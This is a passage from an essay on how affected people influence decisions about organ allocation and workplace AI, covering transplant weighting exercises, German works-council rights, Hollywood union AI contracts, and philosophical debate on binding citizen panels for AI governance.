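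In August the committee heard that age matching might violate the Age Discrimination Act. Friedewald, who served on the committee, told KFF Health News that the Department of Justice had objected, "so we dropped it". In its own account, the network mentions only legal experts. By the end of the year the committee was no longer considering age matching, according to UNOS (2013).

Public comment, including opposition from patients, had not stopped age matching by June. The legal objection then stopped it within months. The comments may have prompted someone to raise the legal question, since many commenters complained of age discrimination, but the network's timeline doesn't show who raised it. The network recorded no legal objection to LYFT, so opposition from patients and professionals is the better explanation in that case.

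### The kidney compromise

The committee kept the plan for the best 20% of kidneys and returned to waiting time as the main factor for most of the others. The new formula identifies the patients likely to live longest by their age, time on dialysis, any earlier transplant and whether they have diabetes. The committee had worried that age matching used age as a hard dividing line. Because of the legal advice, the formula instead uses age as one of four predictors, so age still affects who gets the best kidneys.

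Patients in the same category are ranked by points. Under the 2012 proposal, patients earned one point for each year of waiting and four if they had once donated an organ. Patients whose immune systems would reject almost any kidney could get up to 202 points, because suitable kidneys are so rare for them.

The network expected the proposal to add 8,380 years of life annually, about 27% less than the figure presented in Dallas. The two projections were made more than five years apart and may not have covered the same patients, so the difference between them gives only a rough idea of what the network gave up to protect older patients' access.

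The new formula took effect on 4 December 2014. It counts waiting time from the start of dialysis, even if a patient joins the list later, as people with poor access to healthcare often do. Robinson reports that racial gaps in the chance of a transplant then narrowed greatly. Some areas already counted time this way under local exceptions to the national rules, so the idea did not originate in the public debate.

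Geography got hardly any attention in the ten-year debate. In 2017 Miriam Holman, a New York patient who needed a lung, sued because lungs from nearby New Jersey could go to patients farther away in that state's zone. Robinson says the courts then forced the network to replace the zones, in less than a week, with circles around the donor's hospital. Her lawsuit changed the policy faster than any patient on the board seems to have done by voting, although a court can act only when the law gives it grounds.

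### How pairwise comparisons become weights

The circles also had arbitrary edges. The lung rules sorted patients into 36 classes, and a patient 249 nautical miles from the donor could come ahead of a much sicker one 251 miles away. The lung committee therefore designed a single score of up to 100 points. The score is the sum of the patient's ratings on each factor, each multiplied by that factor's weight. A patient rated 75.608 out of 100 for urgency, which has a weight of 25%, gets 18.902 points for it.

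The weights can change which candidate ranks first. In a hypothetical score with only two factors, urgency and survival after the transplant, candidate A rates 0.9 on urgency and 0.4 on survival, while candidate B rates 0.5 and 0.9. With equal weights, B ranks first, 0.70 to 0.65. If urgency has a weight of 0.7 and survival 0.3, A ranks first, 0.75 to 0.62. A ranks first whenever the weight on urgency is above 5/9, or about 56%.

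The network used the analytic hierarchy process to find out what weights people wanted. Participants compared two factors at a time, rating each pair on a scale from 1, for equal importance, to 9, for an extreme difference. Suppose someone thinks urgency is twice as important as survival, and survival twice as important as access. The three factors are then in the ratio 4:2:1, so their weights are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7.

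People's answers don't always fit together this neatly. The same person might say that urgency is only three times as important as access. One common solution is to multiply each factor's ratios to all three factors, including itself, and take the cube root:

- Urgency: the cube root of 1 × 2 × 3, or about 1.82.
- Survival: the cube root of 1/2 × 1 × 2, which is 1.
- Access: the cube root of 1/3 × 1/2 × 1, or about 0.55.

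Dividing each result by their total gives weights of about 54%, 30% and 16%.

This method lets people express a view without learning transplant medicine. But participants could weigh only the factors the committee had chosen, and the exercise didn't cover how to rate patients on each factor. Those ratings contain value judgements too. The urgency scale, for example, gives a day much more weight for a patient with four days to live than for one with 100. The committee reasoned that a day is a quarter of the first patient's remaining time to find a lung, but only a hundredth of the second's.

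### Who took part in the lung exercise

Alcorn (2020) reports in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise* that 196 people completed the exercise. About 44% worked at transplant hospitals and 31% were in the patient group, which included relatives and donors. The average participant took eight minutes. According to OPTN (2020), many in the patient group lived around Washington, DC, because a committee member there had encouraged them to take part. Only 17% of the group, about ten people, were waiting for a transplant or had a relative who was. Alcorn reminded the committee that the exercise was "not a public opinion survey".

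Alcorn's main comparison weighted six groups equally, including patients, hospital professionals and laboratory professionals. This kept hospital staff from dominating the result, but it also cut the patients' share from 31% to 17%. The laboratory group, with about eight people, counted as much as all the patients combined.

The table compares these results with the old policy, the committee's final answers to the same exercise (OPTN, 2021), and the weights the board approved.

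| Factor | Old policy | Public exercise | Committee's final exercise | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 7% | 18% | 29% | 25% |
| Survival after transplant | 3% | 19% | 13% | 25% |
| Age (priority for children) | 4% | 22% | 31% | 20% |
| Biology that makes a match harder | 5% | 18% | 17% | 15% |
| Past living donor | None | 11% | 4% | 5% |
| Distance and efficiency | 81% | 10% | 6% | 10% |

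The old policy had no explicit weights, so researchers estimated them from past rankings. The 81% for distance comes from comparing a patient at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away. Over realistic distances, the figure would be much lower, though still higher than for any other factor.

### What the exercise changed

The adopted weights are closer to the public's than to those from the committee's final exercise. They differ from the public's by a total of 24 percentage points and from the committee's by 34.

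The best evidence of influence comes from how the committee weighed urgency against survival. The old lung score gave urgency twice the weight of survival, and the committee's first exercise favoured urgency by about 75 to 25. Every group in the public exercise gave survival more weight than the old score did. Hospital professionals stayed closest to the old balance, but even they favoured urgency by only 56 to 44. Their weights would put candidate A just ahead of B, by 0.680 to 0.676. After discussing the public results, the committee repeated its exercise and still gave urgency more than twice the weight of survival. But it asked for a simulation of equal weights because the public had favoured them, and it eventually adopted them.

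The simulations also influenced this choice. Among the options in the second round, equal weights of 25% gave the best combined survival before and after a transplant. Counting urgency double prevented more deaths on the waiting list, with 231 simulated deaths compared with 260 under equal weights and 435 under the old policy. The public exercise probably got equal weights onto the list of options, and the simulations then gave a committee that had preferred urgency a reason to accept them.

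Comments from the exercise may also have changed how the committee measured survival. Some participants said that one year was too short, and the committee switched to five years after an analysis found that five-year predictions were about as reliable as one-year ones.

The public wanted past living donors to get more weight than the committee gave them. The committee said that such donors very rarely need a lung, and that giving them more weight would mean less for something else. The second reason is weak. If all the other weights shrink in proportion, patients who have never donated stay in the same order, and the extra weight only moves the rare past donor further up the list. The committee could have given donors the weight the public wanted with very little effect on other patients, though the public had little to gain from it either.

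The formal comment period in August and September 2021 had less effect on the weights. Some people argued that predictions of survival were too uncertain to deserve as much weight as urgency, but the committee kept both at 25%. It made smaller changes, mostly to the process for patients whose score doesn't reflect their condition. OPTN (2021) records general support for the proposal and requests for careful monitoring. The board approved the proposal that December (OPTN, 2022). People who took part in 2020 had a better chance of changing the weights, because the committee hadn't yet decided which ones to simulate.

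### Do patient members sway the professionals?

The lung exercise is evidence that outside views can sway an expert committee, but patients gave less than a third of the answers, and the exercise didn't test the influence of patients who sit on committees. The best account of those patients' role is *Voices in the Code*, Robinson's history of the kidney revision. It describes how patients, surgeons, data scientists and officials gradually built a shared understanding of what was possible.

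In his talk on the same history, Robinson suggests why patients might have more influence than their share of the votes implies. The committees tried hard to reach consensus, partly because anyone who lost could turn to the courts, Congress or the executive branch. The same people also met for years, often in person, and some activists were patients of the doctors making the policy. Such relationships probably make it harder for doctors to dismiss a patient's objection, but they may also discourage patients from opposing doctors. Robinson says participants were "sort of worn down" until they accepted a compromise, which could mean that the debate persuaded them or tired them out.

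The network's meeting summaries don't settle the question, and neither does the study of FDA committees. The summary for 15 October 2020 attributes remarks to "a member" or "an attendee" and lists committee members without identifying which, if any, represent patients. A better test would be to find proposals on which patient members and professionals initially disagreed and check which side changed its position.

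Giving lay people more power wouldn't guarantee fairer decisions. In the early 1960s Belding Scribner, a doctor in Washington State, had four dialysis machines and far more patients who needed them. Doctors decided who was medically eligible, and a committee of lay people chose among those patients. Robinson says the evidence suggests that the committee favoured men who earned an income and had families to support. Its members had a decision right that no patient on the transplant network's board holds alone, but no published formula that anyone could check for this kind of bias.

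It also matters which patients hold the seats. A 25-year-old who may need several kidneys in a lifetime and a 60-year-old who needs one have opposing interests in a rule about age, and either could fill a seat reserved for patients. Robinson adds that many people who could benefit from a transplant never join the waiting list because they lack good access to healthcare. They are unlikely to hold seats for candidates and recipients, and no change to the weights can help them until a hospital puts them on the list.

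## Works councils and unions: binding rights over AI at work

German employees elect works councils to represent them at their workplace. On some questions, an employer can't go ahead without the council's agreement or a ruling from a neutral board, whereas the professionals on the transplant network's board can outvote its patients. Hollywood's unions don't have the works councils' right to block a technology, but their members can refuse to work until the studios offer acceptable terms. Writers and performers both went on strike in 2023, partly over AI.

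### When a German employer needs the works council's agreement

Section 87(1) no. 6 of Germany's Works Constitution Act gives works councils a say over technical devices designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. German courts read "designed to" as covering any device that can monitor employees, even if the employer doesn't plan to use it that way. Most workplace software records who did what and when, so the rule applies to a system that ranks call-centre staff and to a writing assistant if managers can see what employees type into it.

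An employer that wants to introduce such a system has to go through these steps:

1. It tells the works council what the system does and what data it collects.
2. The two sides negotiate a works agreement, a written contract that applies directly to the employees it covers. It might forbid the employer to rank individuals, for example, or require it to delete the logs after 30 days.
3. If they can't agree, either side can take the dispute to a conciliation board. Each side appoints the same number of members, and they choose an impartial chair together. If they can't agree on a chair, a labour court appoints one.
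4. The board votes without the chair first. If there is no majority, the members discuss the matter again and the chair joins the second vote.
5. The board's decision replaces the missing agreement. Either side has two weeks to ask a labour court to overturn it for exceeding the board's discretion.

If the employer introduces the system without an agreement or a board decision, the works council can ask a labour court to order the employer to stop. The court can fine an employer that disobeys.

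The works council can therefore stop the employer from acting alone, but the AI system may still go ahead. If the dispute reaches the board, the chair will often have the deciding vote. Neither side can be sure how the chair will vote, so both have a reason to settle earlier. The law determines when the employer needs an agreement, so the employer can't avoid the process by not asking, as a company at L3 on the Democracy Levels scale can.

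Section 90 of the same act gives works councils a weaker right, to be consulted. The employer must tell the works council about planned technical systems and working methods in good time, and discuss their effects early enough to take its suggestions into account, but the employer still makes the decision. A 2021 reform added AI to section 90 by name. It also made it easier for a works council to bring in an outside expert at the employer's expense when it has to assess AI, whereas Oakland's privacy commissioners have no full-time staff.

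The stronger right applies only when a system monitors employees, and employees sometimes fear other effects of AI more. A translation system could replace half a department without recording anything about the people who remain. The employer would have to inform and consult the works council under section 90, and the council could negotiate redundancy terms if many jobs were lost, but it couldn't use the monitoring rule to block the system.

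### The Hamburg ruling on ChatGPT

The first German ruling on ChatGPT and works councils shows another limit. A global medical technology manufacturer let employees use ChatGPT and similar tools at work voluntarily, through private accounts and at their own expense (Fingerle and Schubert, 2024). The company published guidelines on its intranet. The works council sought a temporary injunction to ban the tools and remove the guidelines, arguing that the company had grossly violated the council's rights.

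The Hamburg Labour Court rejected the application on 16 January 2024. LexBlog reports that the court found no right of co-determination under three parts of section 87(1), covering conduct at work, monitoring technology and health protection. The law firm Bird & Bird explains that the court saw no risk of surveillance because employees used the tool voluntarily and only through a web browser.

This was a first-instance decision in urgent proceedings, so other courts needn't follow it. Loschelder's *ArbG Hamburg* (2024), another law firm's summary, limits it to cases where the employer supplies no AI system of its own and doesn't require anyone to use one. An employer that buys company accounts and can read the logs would find it much harder to rely on the decision.

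The ruling gives employers an incentive to rely on private chatbot accounts, which let them avoid negotiating, rather than pay for a more secure system, which probably requires an agreement first. Yet private accounts are usually worse for confidential information, because the employer has little control over what happens to a product design once someone has pasted it into a chatbot.

Public employees have staff councils under separate laws. Zöllner (2024), in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung im Hochschul- und Wissenschaftsbetrieb*, notes that the federal law on staff councils lacks the AI provisions that private-sector works councils got, and that some observers want parliament to add them. But he questions whether the omission shows that public employees have weaker rights. The federal law has a rule on monitoring technology that can apply to an AI system even though the rule doesn't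 mention AI.

### What Hollywood's writers demanded and what they got

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) negotiates for about 11,500 film and television writers. The Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP) negotiates for the studios and streaming services. US law requires the two sides to bargain in good faith but doesn't require them to agree, so a union that dislikes the final offer has to accept it or strike.

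As talks broke down, the WGA (2023) published a chart comparing its demands as of 1 May 2023 with the studios' replies. The studios rejected all three AI demands and offered annual meetings about advances in technology. The writers went on strike for nearly five months. The full AI terms of the resulting contract appear in *What the 2023 Hollywood Writers' Agreement Says About the Use of AI* (2023).

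| WGA demand, May 2023 | Final terms, September 2023 |
|---|---|
| AI can't write or rewrite scripts | AI isn't a "writer", and its output isn't "literary material" under the contract |
| Studios can't use AI text as source material | If a studio gives a writer unpublished AI text to work from, the text can't reduce the writer's pay or credit |
| Studios can't train AI on writers' scripts | No ban, but the guild keeps the right to argue that the law already forbids it |
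| (Studios' counter-offer: annual meetings) | Meetings at least twice a year if the guild asks for them |

The second row matters most for pay. Writers normally earn less for rewriting a screenplay than for writing one, so without a rule, a studio could generate a poor screenplay with AI and hire someone to fix it at the lower rate. Under the contract, the studio must pay that person at least the minimum for a full screenplay, plus the extra amount due when a writer starts with no assigned material. If the studio then hires a second writer, the second writer gets the rewrite rate and the first keeps their claim to credit.

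The studio must also tell writers if it gives them AI-generated material, and it can't require them to use a program such as ChatGPT to write. It can require them to use AI that doesn't write, such as a plagiarism detector. Writers need the studio's consent before using AI. The AI terms don't forbid a studio to generate a script, although the guild's summary says that AI "can't write or rewrite literary material", which is true mainly by definition. The terms make generating a script less useful as a way to cut writers' pay, and other parts of the contract require studios to employ writers on some series.

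### Did the strike change the AI terms?

The evidence of influence is better here than for most consultations, because the studios' starting position, the writers' demands and the final contract are all in writing. The studios had wanted to leave AI until 2026, according to Fortune (2023). In August, when the writers had been on strike for more than three months, the studios offered a promise that writers "will not be disadvantaged" if AI wrote part of a script, according to ABC News' *Writers Guild sharply rebukes latest offer from Hollywood studios* (2023). In its *Negotiations Update 8-24-23* (2023), the WGA acknowledged "movement on their part regarding AI protections" and credited the strike for the studios' willingness to discuss more issues. The guild had an obvious reason to give its members the credit, but the timing is consistent with its account.

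The studios gave up little by accepting some of the final terms. In a statement of 4 May, the AMPTP (2023) pointed out that the existing contract already limited "writer" to people, and that nobody could copyright AI-generated material. A studio that can't own an AI-generated script has a good reason to want a human writer. The rules on pay, disclosure and compulsory use were more of a concession. The strike was also about pay and staffing, and performers joined the writers on the picket lines in July, so we can't tell from the record how long the studios would have resisted over AI alone.

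The writers' demand over AI training was the one that failed. The studios still refused it in August, and the final contract left the issue to the courts. The writers also had a weak legal position, because the studios usually own the copyright in the scripts they write. In December 2024 the guild wrote to seven studio heads, urging them to act against AI companies that had used those scripts without permission. A union can bargain with the companies that employ its members, but an AI developer that employs no screenwriters has no reason to negotiate with the guild.

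### Digital copies of performers

Studios can use AI to create digital replicas of a performer's voice or likeness for new performances. In 2023 SAG-AFTRA, the union for actors and other performers, wanted performers to be able to refuse this and to be paid if they agreed. It also wanted a ban on training AI on their work without permission. LAist's *WGA says studios are trying to get striking writers to cave* reports that the union rejected what the studios called a groundbreaking proposal to protect performers' likenesses. The contracts that ended the strike introduced rules on consent and pay for replicas.

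Three years later the union went back to negotiate over the gaps in those rules. The table is based on the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), which agents received before performers voted on the deal.

| Situation | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| The studio makes a replica from existing footage, without scanning the performer | Protection unclear | Same protection as for a scanned performer |
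| The studio alters a performance without asking again | Allowed within what was "scripted, performed and/or recorded" | Same rule, but "scripted" means a script the performer had by the last day they performed the scene |
| The studio uses a replica to dub a performance into another language | No consent needed | Consent needed if filming starts on or after 1 July 2027 |
| The studio uses a replica that someone else made | Consent needed, pay open to negotiation | Consent needed, with at least the daily minimum and any residuals a live performer would earn |

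Residuals are payments for reuse, such as when a film moves to a streaming service. The change to "scripted" closes a loophole. Without it, a studio could have rewritten a scene after filming and claimed that the script called for the altered version.

The 2026 deal also bars studios from using a performer's replica during a strike if the use requires the performer's consent and the performer could refuse to work. This protects the union's bargaining power as well as its members' likenesses, because a studio that could use copies of its cast during a strike would have less reason to negotiate.

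Since 2025, the SAG-AFTRA commercials contract has required companies to describe the intended use of a replica at least 48 hours in advance and get the performer's written consent, according to ILN IP Insider's *New SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract Is Now in Effect* (2025). Performers ratified two new television animation agreements with the studios in October 2026, according to Ray's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts* (2026).

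### Actors who don't exist

A "synthetic" is an AI-generated character that looks like a real actor but doesn't copy anyone recognisable. The best-known example is Tilly Norwood, whose creator said in 2025 that a talent agency would soon sign her. Consent rules don't help with synthetics because there is nobody to ask for consent.

Before the 2026 talks, people in the industry expected SAG-AFTRA to propose a "Tilly tax", under which a studio using a synthetic performer would pay into a fund what it would have paid a human one. This would remove much of the saving. Two studio sources quoted in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* called the tax a nonstarter because studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical.

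The two sides agreed on a procedure instead. Studios accept a principle "strongly favoring human performances" and say they don't intend to use a synthetic in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. They must notify the union, bargain with it, and show that the synthetic is better than a digital replica of a real performer. The last condition is probably the most useful, because a studio could say a scene is too dangerous for an actor but would find it harder to explain why it couldn't use a paid actor's replica. If a studio breaks these commitments, the union can seek damages from an arbitrator, who can award more than a performer would have earned.

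The contract doesn't define "significant additional value", according to TheWrap's sources. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, sees the uncertainty as a deterrent. Whether it deters studios depends on how often the union wins and how much it gets. Suppose a role would have paid $30,000. Under the tax, the studio would always pay that amount. If the union won one arbitration in three, damages would have to average $90,000 per win to cost the studio as much, leaving aside legal fees and delay.

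Chuck Slavin, a background actor who had run for union president, objected that the deal "normalizes the use of AI replicas and synthetic performers", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA members approve deal with major studios* (2026). He has a point, since the contract sets out how a studio can justify using a synthetic performer. But the 2023 contract already allowed synthetic performers after notice and bargaining, so the new terms are stricter. A ban would have protected performers better, but the union had no way to get one.

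### Training data in the 2026 contracts

Writers raised AI training again in 2026 and got a right to information. If a studio licenses their scripts to train a commercial AI system, it must notify the guild in writing, and the guild can ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers (WGA). The studio doesn't have to pay them (Infobae, *Los guionistas de Hollywood ratificaron el contrato de cuatro años*, 2026).

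Performers got a similar clause, which applies when a studio earns money by licensing their performances to an unaffiliated company for a public, commercial AI system. A studio that trains a model for its own use doesn't have to notify the union under this clause. On training, two unions that could shut down most of Hollywood got something close to the consultation right in section 90 of the German act. British creators, who could only lobby and answer a consultation, didn't get a legal duty to disclose training data either.

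One reason is that writers had more urgent demands. Their health fund was losing money, and the studios agreed to put in an extra $280 million. Work was also scarce. In the Los Angeles Times' *Writers Guild members ratify new contract with studios* (2026), John August, who co-chaired the guild's negotiating committee, said members' first reaction to the deal was relief at avoiding a strike "in the midst of this contraction". A strike threat is weaker when employers need fewer workers, so if AI reduces demand for writers, it will also reduce their power to negotiate over AI.

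### Have the studios kept to the terms?

The guild's magazine, Written By, reported in 2025 that the guild had met separately with every major studio, as the 2023 contract allows, and had seen no evidence that the studios were using AI to generate written material or assigning writers to work on it.

This is encouraging, and the guild would have had every reason to publicise a violation. But it relies heavily on what studios disclose and writers notice. An executive could use a chatbot to draft script notes or an outline without the writer knowing. The finding also doesn't show that the contract kept studios from using AI scripts. They may have avoided them because they couldn't copyright them or because the scripts weren't good enough. A better test would compare these studios with similar producers that haven't signed the contract.

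The rules on synthetics are newer, and their usefulness will depend on the first few arbitrations. Studios could learn more from one clear ruling on "significant additional value" than from the principle in the contract.

### Delay and cost

Employers mainly object that binding rules come too early and slow them down. In May 2023 the AMPTP said that AI raised "hard, important creative and legal questions" and needed much more discussion. This objection had some merit, as the unclear wording about scripts and replicas in the performers' 2023 contract shows how hard it is to write rules for a new technology. But a contract expires, so the two sides could correct it three years later. By that reasoning, the four-year term of the 2026 contracts, which the studios proposed, is a step backwards, because the current AI terms will run until 2030 unless both sides agree to reopen them.

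Crabtree-Ireland expects bargaining and arbitration over a synthetic to take about a month, which a producer would have to build into the shooting schedule. That could be expensive for a film with a studio already booked, and the union is counting on that expense. In Germany, the employer pays for the conciliation board, and the act requires the board to start promptly but sets no deadline for it to finish. A works council can use this to get concessions on matters unrelated to monitoring, and an employer in a hurry may find it cheaper to agree.

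The cost of the AI terms alone is unknown. In August 2023 the WGA estimated that its whole set of demands would cost each company between 0.004% of annual revenue (Apple) and 0.206% (Netflix). These figures make the guild's case look stronger than it is, because they compare costs with revenue rather than profit, and most of Apple's revenue has nothing to do with films. The strike itself was expensive for both sides. The writers' health plan lost $122 million in 2023 and 2024, partly because the strike reduced work, according to TheWrap's *WGA Members Overwhelmingly Vote to Ratify New Studio Deal With 90.4% Approval*.

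### A seat, a veto or a strike

German employees also have seats on company boards, and the limits of those seats show what the works council's right adds. In most companies with more than 500 employees, workers elect a third of the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. In those with more than 2,000, they elect half, but the shareholders' side can choose the chair if the two sides can't agree on one, and the chair has a second vote in a tie. Worker representatives can hear of a plan early and argue against it, but a united shareholders' side can approve it without them.

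A works council can stop a single monitoring system from starting without persuading anyone on the employer's side or putting anyone's wages at risk. Its power is narrow, though, and the act forbids it to call a strike. A union can bargain over much more. The writers could make demands about anything from credits to health insurance, but striking cost them months of income, and they had to trade some demands for others.

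A veto is therefore better suited to dealing with new AI tools as they keep arriving, and a strike to setting the general terms on which employers use them. Workers would probably do best with both. Many German workplaces have a works council and a union contract.

### Who has no vote

All of these rights belong to workers, and often only to some of them. Employees elect the works council, but freelancers and customers don't. If a call centre introduces AI that analyses recorded calls, the works council can bargain over what the employer learns about its staff. The callers, who are on the same recordings, have to rely on data protection law. Viewers had no vote on synthetic actors, although some might like cheaper films and others might want to know whether they are watching a person.

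Union members can lose too. *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (Dalton, 2026) reports that about 19% of eligible SAG-AFTRA members voted on the 2026 deal and 91% of those voters approved it, so about 17% of eligible members actively supported it. The rest didn't necessarily oppose it, but a background actor whose job is easier to replace than a star's had only one vote among many, on a package that also covered pensions and pay.

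The contract the WGA negotiated for writers didn't cover the guild's own office staff. When writers ratified their 2026 deal, employees of the guild's western branch had been on strike for two months, and one of their demands was protection from AI.

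## Arguments for and against giving affected people the final decision

Works councils and unions give some workers binding power over AI. People who use a chatbot, apply for welfare or live under police cameras rarely have such power, and philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether they should.

### Why advice may not be enough

A user who dislikes one chatbot can usually switch to another, but a welfare applicant can't choose a different city's fraud-screening system without moving. Ovadya and colleagues think an organisation has a stronger moral reason to give up a decision if it affects outsiders who can't reasonably opt out, and if the effects are serious enough to justify a democratic process. Their examples include the safety standards a model must meet before release, and major changes to a model that many people have come to depend on.

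One counterargument is that bearing the burden of a decision entitles people to fair treatment and a share in making it, but not to control over it. Every formula for allocating kidneys makes some patients wait longer, and those patients can't all make the final decision. A veto also protects existing practices, including the caseworkers' biases in Amsterdam. But this argument doesn't explain why an organisation that bears little of the burden should make the final decision instead.

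Conflicts of interest make it harder to justify leaving the final decision to companies. Facebook waived its turnout threshold when voters supported its proposal and applied it when they didn't. In *Beyond Participatory AI*, Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) argue that participation lacks "teeth" as long as developers decide whom to invite and which suggestions to consider. They compare developers to a benevolent dictator, whose subjects have no guarantee that good treatment will last. They acknowledge that the comparison may seem extreme, but participants in Anthropic's experiment had no way to keep their disability principle when the company rewrote Claude's constitution.

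However, a conflict of interest is a reason to limit the company's power, but not necessarily to give that power to affected people, who have interests too. A regulator could make the final decision instead. Maas and Moreno Inglés want to go further and explore new forms of ownership, such as cooperatives, because they think developers' power comes partly from owning data and computing power. But a chatbot company owned by its users could still harm people who don't use its chatbot.

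Consultation without effect also wastes people's effort. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, warn of "epistemic exploitation", in which one group's knowledge mainly benefits another. People who review an AI tool on behalf of those it affects may mostly help its owner introduce it more smoothly and profitably. Wielinga and Buijsman suggest paying participants, which is fair and would let more people take part, but doesn't oblige anyone to act on their advice.

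Giving people binding power might exhaust them even more than consulting them does, because making a decision takes more work than giving an opinion. The kidney revision lasted ten years and, according to Robinson, wore its participants down. Fatigue is therefore a good reason to consult people less often and only on questions that are still open, whether or not their answer is binding.

People may value the power to change a decision even if they don't use it. Wielinga and Buijsman cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2019), in which an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. Explaining how the algorithm worked didn't make people think it was fairer. Letting them discuss and change the result did, although 80% of the groups left it as it was. But Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge another possible explanation, that the participants discovered they couldn't improve on the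 algorithm's result.

### Lafont and Landemore on binding panels

Millions of people can't study a question together, so many proposals for public control of AI rely on citizen panels. In *Democracy without Shortcuts*, the political philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that giving a panel binding power requires "blind deference" from everyone else.

A panel starts out resembling the public, but its members then hear evidence that the public hasn't heard, and some change their minds. By the time they vote, their opinions may no longer match those of the people they represent, and those people can't remove them. The presence of people like you on the panel may not be a good reason to trust its decision, because panels usually disagree and you can't tell which side you would have joined.

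If Taiwan's panel had been binding and had needed a 60% majority to act, the fall in support for making platforms disclose their algorithms would have blocked a measure that most people outside the panel probably still supported. The discussion may have revealed a real flaw in the proposal, or it may have been one-sided, and an outsider would find it hard to tell which. Lafont would use such panels to inform public debate and leave the decision to the wider public and its institutions.

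The political theorist Hélène Landemore defends lawmaking assemblies of ordinary citizens picked by lot. In *Open Democracy*, she argues that a lottery gives everyone an equal chance to govern, whereas elections favour people with unusual advantages. She also wants the assembly to work in public, take proposals from outsiders and be subject to referendums that citizens can demand. Citizens already defer to legislators on laws they have never read, and with these safeguards they wouldn't have to defer to the assembly blindly.

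Landemore's answer is persuasive for a national assembly with these safeguards, but less so for a company's panel that meets for a weekend and that voters can't challenge by referendum. Lafont's objection is also weaker for a company's panel, because voters don't lose power when a panel takes over a decision from Anthropic or OpenAI, as they would if it took one over from an elected parliament. Without the panel, the decision would usually be made by company staff, whom the public can't remove either.

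Politicians might treat a company's panel as a substitute for legislation. *Power to the People?* (2022) warns that participation organised by private companies can't replace democratic politics, and that democratic institutions and laws should settle some norms. Ovadya and colleagues agree that government action is crucial. They add that companies can act faster than governments and know their own systems better, and that AI crosses borders, beyond which a government has little authority.

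A citizen panel also gives the final decision to the general public rather than to the people most affected. *Democratising AI* (2023) argues that combining stakeholder input with a representative panel that decides the recommendations has a better claim to democratic legitimacy than stakeholder input alone. That may be right, but a panel of Amsterdam residents could still have approved Smart Check after listening to welfare recipients.

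### Himmelreich's case against democratising AI

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes involving more people in more decisions about AI. He thinks participation is expensive, so it needs a justification. According to Maas and Moreno Inglés, he accepts that coercive power, pervasive effects on people's lives or involvement in a cooperative system could justify it, but argues that AI doesn't add any of these. For instance, if a court uses a risk score, the coercion comes from the court, which already had that power before it used the score.

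Himmelreich also argues that new forms of participation duplicate existing governance, create moral oversights of their own and are the wrong remedy for the injustices that motivate them. His most awkward point for his opponents is that the most marginalised people often lack the time, money and freedom to organise, so a participatory process can favour people who are already better off. He would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

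Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that AI does coerce people, because medicine, finance and the courts now depend on it and nobody in a modern society can opt out. This stretches the meaning of "coerce" too far, since nobody can opt out of electricity or accounting software either, and that doesn't mean everyone needs a vote on each power station. Their argument that a system's effects can't be separated from its design is stronger, because a choice such as how to define fairness changes whom the system flags.

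Wielinga and Buijsman have a better answer. Social media feeds and search engines have pervasive effects only because of their algorithms, so those effects can't be attributed to an institution that would have had them without the algorithms. They also cite research finding that civil servants in Dutch municipalities often introduce algorithms on their own authority, which weakens the claim that participation duplicates existing oversight. In Amsterdam, the elected city council learned of Smart Check very late.

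But that failure also supports Himmelreich's own remedy. The city could have required a council vote before any trial on real applicants, without giving welfare recipients new powers. Wielinga and Buijsman think this wouldn't always be enough, because an elected government can still introduce a system without giving due weight to the groups it affects. The remaining disagreement, at least about public agencies, is whether a small group needs power of its own when the majority can outvote it.

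Companies have no democratic administration to improve, so for them Himmelreich's remedy depends on a government willing to regulate them. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) call eight sceptical arguments misconceptions, though they accept that democratising AI may have drawbacks. Maas and Moreno Inglés concede more, agreeing with Himmelreich that involving everyone is neither practical nor desirable. They want representative groups to take part instead.

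### Practical objections

A company may need to change a chatbot's behaviour within hours if criminals find a way to misuse it, and no panel can meet that quickly. Ovadya and colleagues reply that democratic processes needn't be slow, and they treat emergencies as a reason to leave more power with the company. For example, the company could act at once and let the change lapse after 60 days unless a panel confirmed it. This wouldn't help a company rushing to release a product before a competitor does. In that case the delay is a real drawback, although giving people time to object may justify it.

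Most people also know little about how AI works. Ovadya and colleagues agree that non-experts shouldn't make technical decisions, just as they shouldn't diagnose patients. But they point out that choices about data and goals often depend on values, and that citizens' assemblies have handled similarly complex problems with expert help. It is hard to decide which questions are technical. Amsterdam's choice of a measure of bias looked technical but depended on values. The public's rule against scary responses had technical side effects, even though it seemed to be a matter of values. A panel should therefore see how a model behaves under its draft rule before voting on it.

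The more power a panel has, the more reason interest groups have to influence it. If a panel of 100 is split 55 to 45, persuading six members to switch reverses the decision. Random selection makes it hard to pack the panel, but whoever writes the briefing and picks the experts can still influence its members. Ovadya and colleagues favour outside organisations that specialise in running such processes, partly to prevent fraud. But an organisation that depends on the company for its next contract isn't fully independent, so it would help if opposing sides could each choose some of the experts.

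Deciding who counts as affected is harder still. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) reports interviews with 12 people who have indirect relationships to AI systems, including activists and people who contribute data. It asks whether everyone is a stakeholder when a system is open to the public, and concludes that even keeping such a large group informed is extremely difficult. A panel of 1,000 people that mirrored the world's population would have about 40 Americans and, on average, fewer than one New Zealander. If the panel mirrored a chatbot's users instead, it would leave out people who lose work to the chatbot or receive scams written with it.

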